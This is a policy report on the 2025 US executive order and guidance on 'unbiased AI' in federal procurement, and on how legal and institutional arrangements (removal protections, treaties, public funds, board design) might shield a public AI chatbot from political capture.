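On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order telling US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (White House, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarises the second principle as a ban on developers intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public.

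The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into guidance that December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). GovExec (2025) reported that models must put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause that would let officials test a supplier's model and end the contract if it failed.

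The order has a reasonable defence. Audits find that models lean left, and both Democrats and Republicans notice it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased and better. A government is also entitled to specify what it buys. Axios reported in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that the guidance read much like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, and that the word "woke" appeared only in the order's title.

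The order is less balanced than the guidance. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that this was its main target. Its idea of neutrality therefore began as one party's complaint. Andrew Hall, who does find a political slant in models, objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's policy did not explain how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticises the guidance as too weak because it does little to scrutinise existing contracts and lets suppliers evaluate themselves, which allows them to choose tests they can pass.

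Industry's main objection was that nobody could be certain of complying. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the GSA that language models give probable answers, not guaranteed ones, and asked it to require only commercially reasonable efforts. The GSA revised the clause, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected in August (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause around the end of September. Some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). In October the Pentagon sent its own guidance to its purchasing officials (Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

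A later Democratic administration could keep the clause and the tests but change which ideas count as dogma. The Federal Communications Commission's "public interest" standard has passed between parties in much the same way. Suppliers can at least object, as Anthropic did to the Pentagon, whereas a government that ran its own model would write the definition, apply it and judge the result itself.

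## Which arrangements have lasted, and against what

A public AI body could more easily resist a government's idea of neutrality if the government could not freely dismiss its directors. In many countries, the government can dismiss the heads of independent bodies only for misconduct or neglect. The leaders of dozens of American agencies had that protection on paper until June 2026, when the Supreme Court took most of it away.

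### Limits on dismissing officials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement because a 1935 precedent had upheld the FTC's protection against dismissal.

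In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises that power for him. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts considered all three executive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar commissions can now probably be dismissed by the president at will, and the ruling may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants.

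On the same day, the court kept one exception, for the Federal Reserve. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the central bank has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms. By five votes to four, the justices let Cook stay in office because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to answer his accusations. They upheld the governors' protection from removal by comparing the Federal Reserve with the national banks of the founding era. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. A public AI agency has no founding-era counterpart to support a similar exception.

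Roberts accepted that some bodies created by Congress, such as Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, have no executive power at all. A body that runs a research computing centre or a chatbot gives no orders to private companies, so its directors could arguably keep their protection from removal.

The US Institute of Peace relied on a similar defence, which had not protected it by November 2025. Congress created it in 1984 as an independent non-profit, with limits on dismissing the twelve directors the president appoints. Trump dismissed the appointed directors in March 2025, and the three officials left on the board replaced the institute's president and handed over its headquarters. A district judge reversed these actions, but D.C. Circuit judges suspended that ruling in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025). They held that a corporation counts as part of the government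 when the government creates it by special law, for government purposes, and keeps the permanent right to appoint most of its directors. They also considered brokering peace talks abroad to be executive power. In November the court refused to lift part of the suspension, as Mealey's *Partial Vacatur Of Stay Pending Appeal In Peace Nonprofit Workers’ Suit Denied* (2025) reported.

Research computing is further from the president's powers than diplomacy, so an AI body might be better protected from presidential control than a diplomatic one. It would be safer still if the president appointed only a minority of its directors, because it would then fall outside the definition of a government corporation. No court has ruled on such a case involving an AI body.

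Staggered terms make a new president wait for vacancies only if the president cannot dismiss board members. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF) and so indirectly the NAIRR computing programme, served staggered six-year terms. *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the administration dismissed members by email in April 2026. One of them put the number at 22, the whole sitting board, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). The White House attributed the dismissals to a possible legal defect in how members are appointed. In The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026), the constitutional scholar H. Jefferson Powell replied that dismissing them would not fix any such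 defect.

The NSF's budget fared better than its board. The year before, the administration had tried to cut the $9 billion budget by more than half, but Congress kept the money. Keeping the budget, however, does not determine how the agency spends it. Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* that the NSF plans to close the unit in the 2027 financial year and that researchers have sued to stop it.

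Trump dismissed two Democrats from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, before their staggered terms ended. The commission has since made action against diversity programmes a priority. One of the dismissed Democrats, Jocelyn Samuels, dropped her lawsuit a week after the Slaughter ruling (Olson and Savage, 2026, *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*).

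Congress can still make a board harder for a president to use. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. A president who emptied the seats would then have a board that could not decide anything. That would be a serious problem for a regulator, but it could be useful for a chatbot, provided that the law kept the service running on its existing instructions until the board could vote again.

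### Treaty bodies

A treaty gives more protection, because no single government can change its terms. Twelve states signed the convention for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954, according to CERN's *Member states*. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires the laboratory to do pure research, avoid military work and publish its results. Each state has one vote on the governing council. According to the treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1960), a member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed its dues for the current and previous years combined.

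A member state that wants to leave CERN has to give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year (LawReader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* reproduces the clause). A new government that wants to leave therefore has to keep paying for at least a year, while a national programme can lose its funding in the next budget.

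Only two members have ever left CERN. According to Physics World's *Austrian physicists protest at CERN pull out*, Yugoslavia left in 1961 and never rejoined, while Spain joined that year, later left, and returned in 1983. Spain had asked for a further 35 per cent off its contribution, and CERN's *Spain quits* reports that the finance committee refused and that the withdrawal took effect on 31 December 1968. Both countries were dictatorships at the time, so neither exit followed an election. The democratic members have changed governments many times since 1954 without leaving.

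Austria came close to withdrawing from CERN in 2009, in a dispute over money within its governing coalition. Its science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed withdrawal on 7 May because the €16 million contribution took up 70 per cent of the country's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences (Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal*, 2009). Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him eleven days later (Physics Today's *Austria to stay in CERN*, 2009).

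CERN is good evidence that a shared research machine can outlast changes of government, and the same should hold for shared AI computing. It is much weaker evidence for a shared chatbot, because a council of governments running one would have to agree on how it answers questions about migration or disputed borders, which CERN's members do not have to do. One hostile member could not impose its answers, but several members with a common interest might.

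### Shares without control

A government that mainly wants a return on its support for AI could own shares and give up the power to use them politically. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes a separate public wealth fund, outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund would have capped votes or none, and any board seats would go to independent trustees with a narrow financial brief. It would have no control over model outputs. The companies would get no bailouts and no relief from competition, liability or safety law.

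Kalash has stakes of 1 to 5 per cent in mind, while Sanders's bill would take half of each company, with voting rights. A smaller stake gives a later government less power to misuse, but it also gives the public less influence over the technology. The conflict of interest remains, because a treasury gains from a high share price whether or not it votes. A smaller stake also wouldn't have prevented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government's leverage came from contracts and security powers.

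Alaska's Permanent Fund, which Kalash mentions as a model for paying citizens a dividend, suggests that later governments would target a fund's payouts rather than its capital. The state constitution protects the capital, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state supreme court upheld the veto.

A passive fund also provides money but no public service. Kalash proposes that governments bargain for other things in return for their support, such as cheap computing for universities and a duty on companies to keep critical public services running. That duty would help if a supplier withdrew access, although a later government could choose not to enforce it.

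### Eight protections compared

In the table, "untested" means that the cases in the earlier sections and above include no clear attempt by a later or hostile government.

| Protection | Cut the money | Replace the leaders | Change the purpose | Abolish the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year money | Failed: Congress cancelled the CPB's advance funding | Failed: three CPB directors eventually left | Untested | Failed: the CPB dissolved itself |
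| Levy outside the budget | Partly held: a German court imposed a rise that one state had blocked | Failed: ZDF's editor-in-chief lost his post | Untested | Held: Swiss voters kept the fee |
| Staggered appointments | Untested | Failed: National Science Board | Failed: US employment commission | Untested |
| Protected tenure | Untested | Failed at the FTC, held so far at the Federal Reserve | Untested | Weak: Swedish governments more often closed agencies run by opponents' appointees |
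| Ownership shared among regions or countries | Held at CERN: Spain could not cut its share and left | Failed: ZDF again | EuroHPC's machines turned to AI by joint decision | Held: CERN outlived two exits |
| Hosting in universities | Failed before the contracts: Edinburgh | Untested | Partly failed: the NSF cancelled researchers' grants | Held: Isambard-AI opened under Labour |
| Private partners | Held on a small scale: NAIRR | Untested | Untested | Held: NAIRR outlived Biden's order |
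| Open release | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Most cells rest on a single case, so the table cannot be used to rank the protections. In these cases, few protections stopped a government from replacing the people in charge. Where a protection held, undoing it would usually have meant breaking a contract, losing outside funding or defeating a referendum. Rules that only prohibited future governments from doing something held less often.

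The open release row is empty because no hostile government has yet tried to close a state-backed model. The case for open release rests on how the technology works rather than on experience.

### A national model service, clause by clause

Suppose a parliamentary democracy with elections every four years wants a chatbot to answer questions about public services. The chatbot would use an open model and cost €30 million a year, though these figures are illustrative. Its founding law might contain eight clauses, each with a likely way to fail.

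1. Separate bodies run the computers, the model and the chatbot, to keep political quarrels away from research computing. The three would duplicate some staff, and a later minister could merge them in the name of efficiency.
2. A foundation runs the chatbot. Universities, regions and library associations choose six of its nine directors, and the government chooses three. The government still pays the bills, so a hint about the next grant may be enough to influence the other six.
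3. The state pays six years' costs, €180 million, into the foundation's account at the start. If the service opens two years before an election, the money covers the whole of the next government's term. A parliament can cancel money it has only approved more easily than money it has already paid. The likeliest failure comes before any election, when the finance ministry refuses to put €180 million into one budget. Popularity is a risk too, because if costs doubled after two years, the remaining €120 million would last two more years instead of four.
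4. Directors serve staggered six-year terms, and the government can dismiss one only for stated misconduct and after a hearing. A new majority could end all the terms by law, as Hungary's did. If the first directors are partisans, the clause protects them as well.
5. Any change to the chatbot's standing instructions needs seven of the nine votes and 14 days' public notice. The government's three directors cannot then force a change, but they can block a correction. Engineers also need an emergency exception for dangerous answers, and a hostile management would be tempted to call its political edits emergencies.
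6. Two outside testers with different methods question the chatbot every week, posing as many kinds of citizen, and begin before it opens. A successor can commission another test that makes the inherited chatbot look biased. Testers may also miss what the answers leave out.
7. The chatbot requires no login and deletes conversations after 30 days. A new government could keep future conversations, but it could not seize the deleted ones. Users may be the ones who wear this clause down, since a chatbot that doesn't know who they are can't explain why their payment stopped.
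8. The foundation publishes the weights, data and code under an irrevocable licence, pays a second host abroad, and owns the service's name and web address. Copies would survive a closure, but they lack the guaranteed availability of a private service, as Tan and colleagues point out. Most citizens would probably not follow the chatbot to a new address.

A parliamentary majority could repeal the whole law within weeks, as Hungary's did with the old media rules. But the new government could not recover money the foundation had already spent or conversations it had deleted, or recall copies that others had downloaded. The rules on directors, votes and testing would last only as long as the majority respected them or a court enforced them.

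The eight clauses would also make the service slower and more expensive, as Moe warned about insulated agencies. A government could reasonably drop the rule on directors' terms first, since governments have often found ways around such terms, and keep the short storage period, which costs little.

### Survivors, supporters and voters

Comparisons of long-lasting institutions mislead if they leave out the ones that failed. Advocates often cite CERN partly because it still exists. Lewis's data on American agencies include those that closed, and insulated agencies still lasted longer. The table also includes failures, such as the CPB, to avoid this bias. This report has no comparable list of treaty bodies, so we can't tell from CERN alone whether treaties make research bodies last or whether governments sign treaties only for projects they already intend to keep.

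Arrangements may also last because they have support across parties, with legal form hardly mattering. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting survived Trump's first term and closed in his second, under the same statute.

This objection is largely right, but a public body's legal form can help it win supporters and give them time to act. Any Swiss citizen can join one of the public broadcaster's four regional associations, and *We needn’t be polemical about the future of the BBC* (Born and Lewis, 2025) credits this engagement with helping to defend the broadcaster's funding. Austria could not just stop paying CERN in the next budget. It had to announce that it was leaving, which gave physicists a chance to protest before the decision was final. A public AI service that few people used would gain little from either arrangement.

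The democratic objection, that voters cannot control a public body if no government can, is harder to answer. Roberts made this argument central to the Slaughter ruling. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", but not when power is spread among officials whom the president cannot dismiss. He added that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

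Critics dispute his account of the law. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses him of mangling the history, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, pointed out that no clause of the Constitution deals specifically with removal. But the democratic argument doesn't depend on American history. Hungary's Media Council supports it, because nine-year terms kept one party's appointees in office against the voters' wishes until a new parliament ended their terms.

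One reply to the argument for direct political control is that it is strongest for bodies that can fine people or forbid things. The FTC can do both, whereas a citizen who dislikes a public chatbot can use another. That reply fails if the government makes the chatbot compulsory. A second reply is that voters can only punish what they can see. They know who dismissed the FTC's commissioners, but they may never learn that a minister had a chatbot's instructions rewritten, so direct control by ministers would not necessarily make anyone accountable.

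The option with the fewest drawbacks is to let parliament keep the final say but require ministers to act openly. A parliamentary majority could change the service's purpose or close it by ordinary law, after a debate and a published reason, but no minister could do either through a private instruction. Stephenson's argument for moderate insulation supports this approach. It would not stop a determined majority, and on democratic grounds it probably shouldn't.
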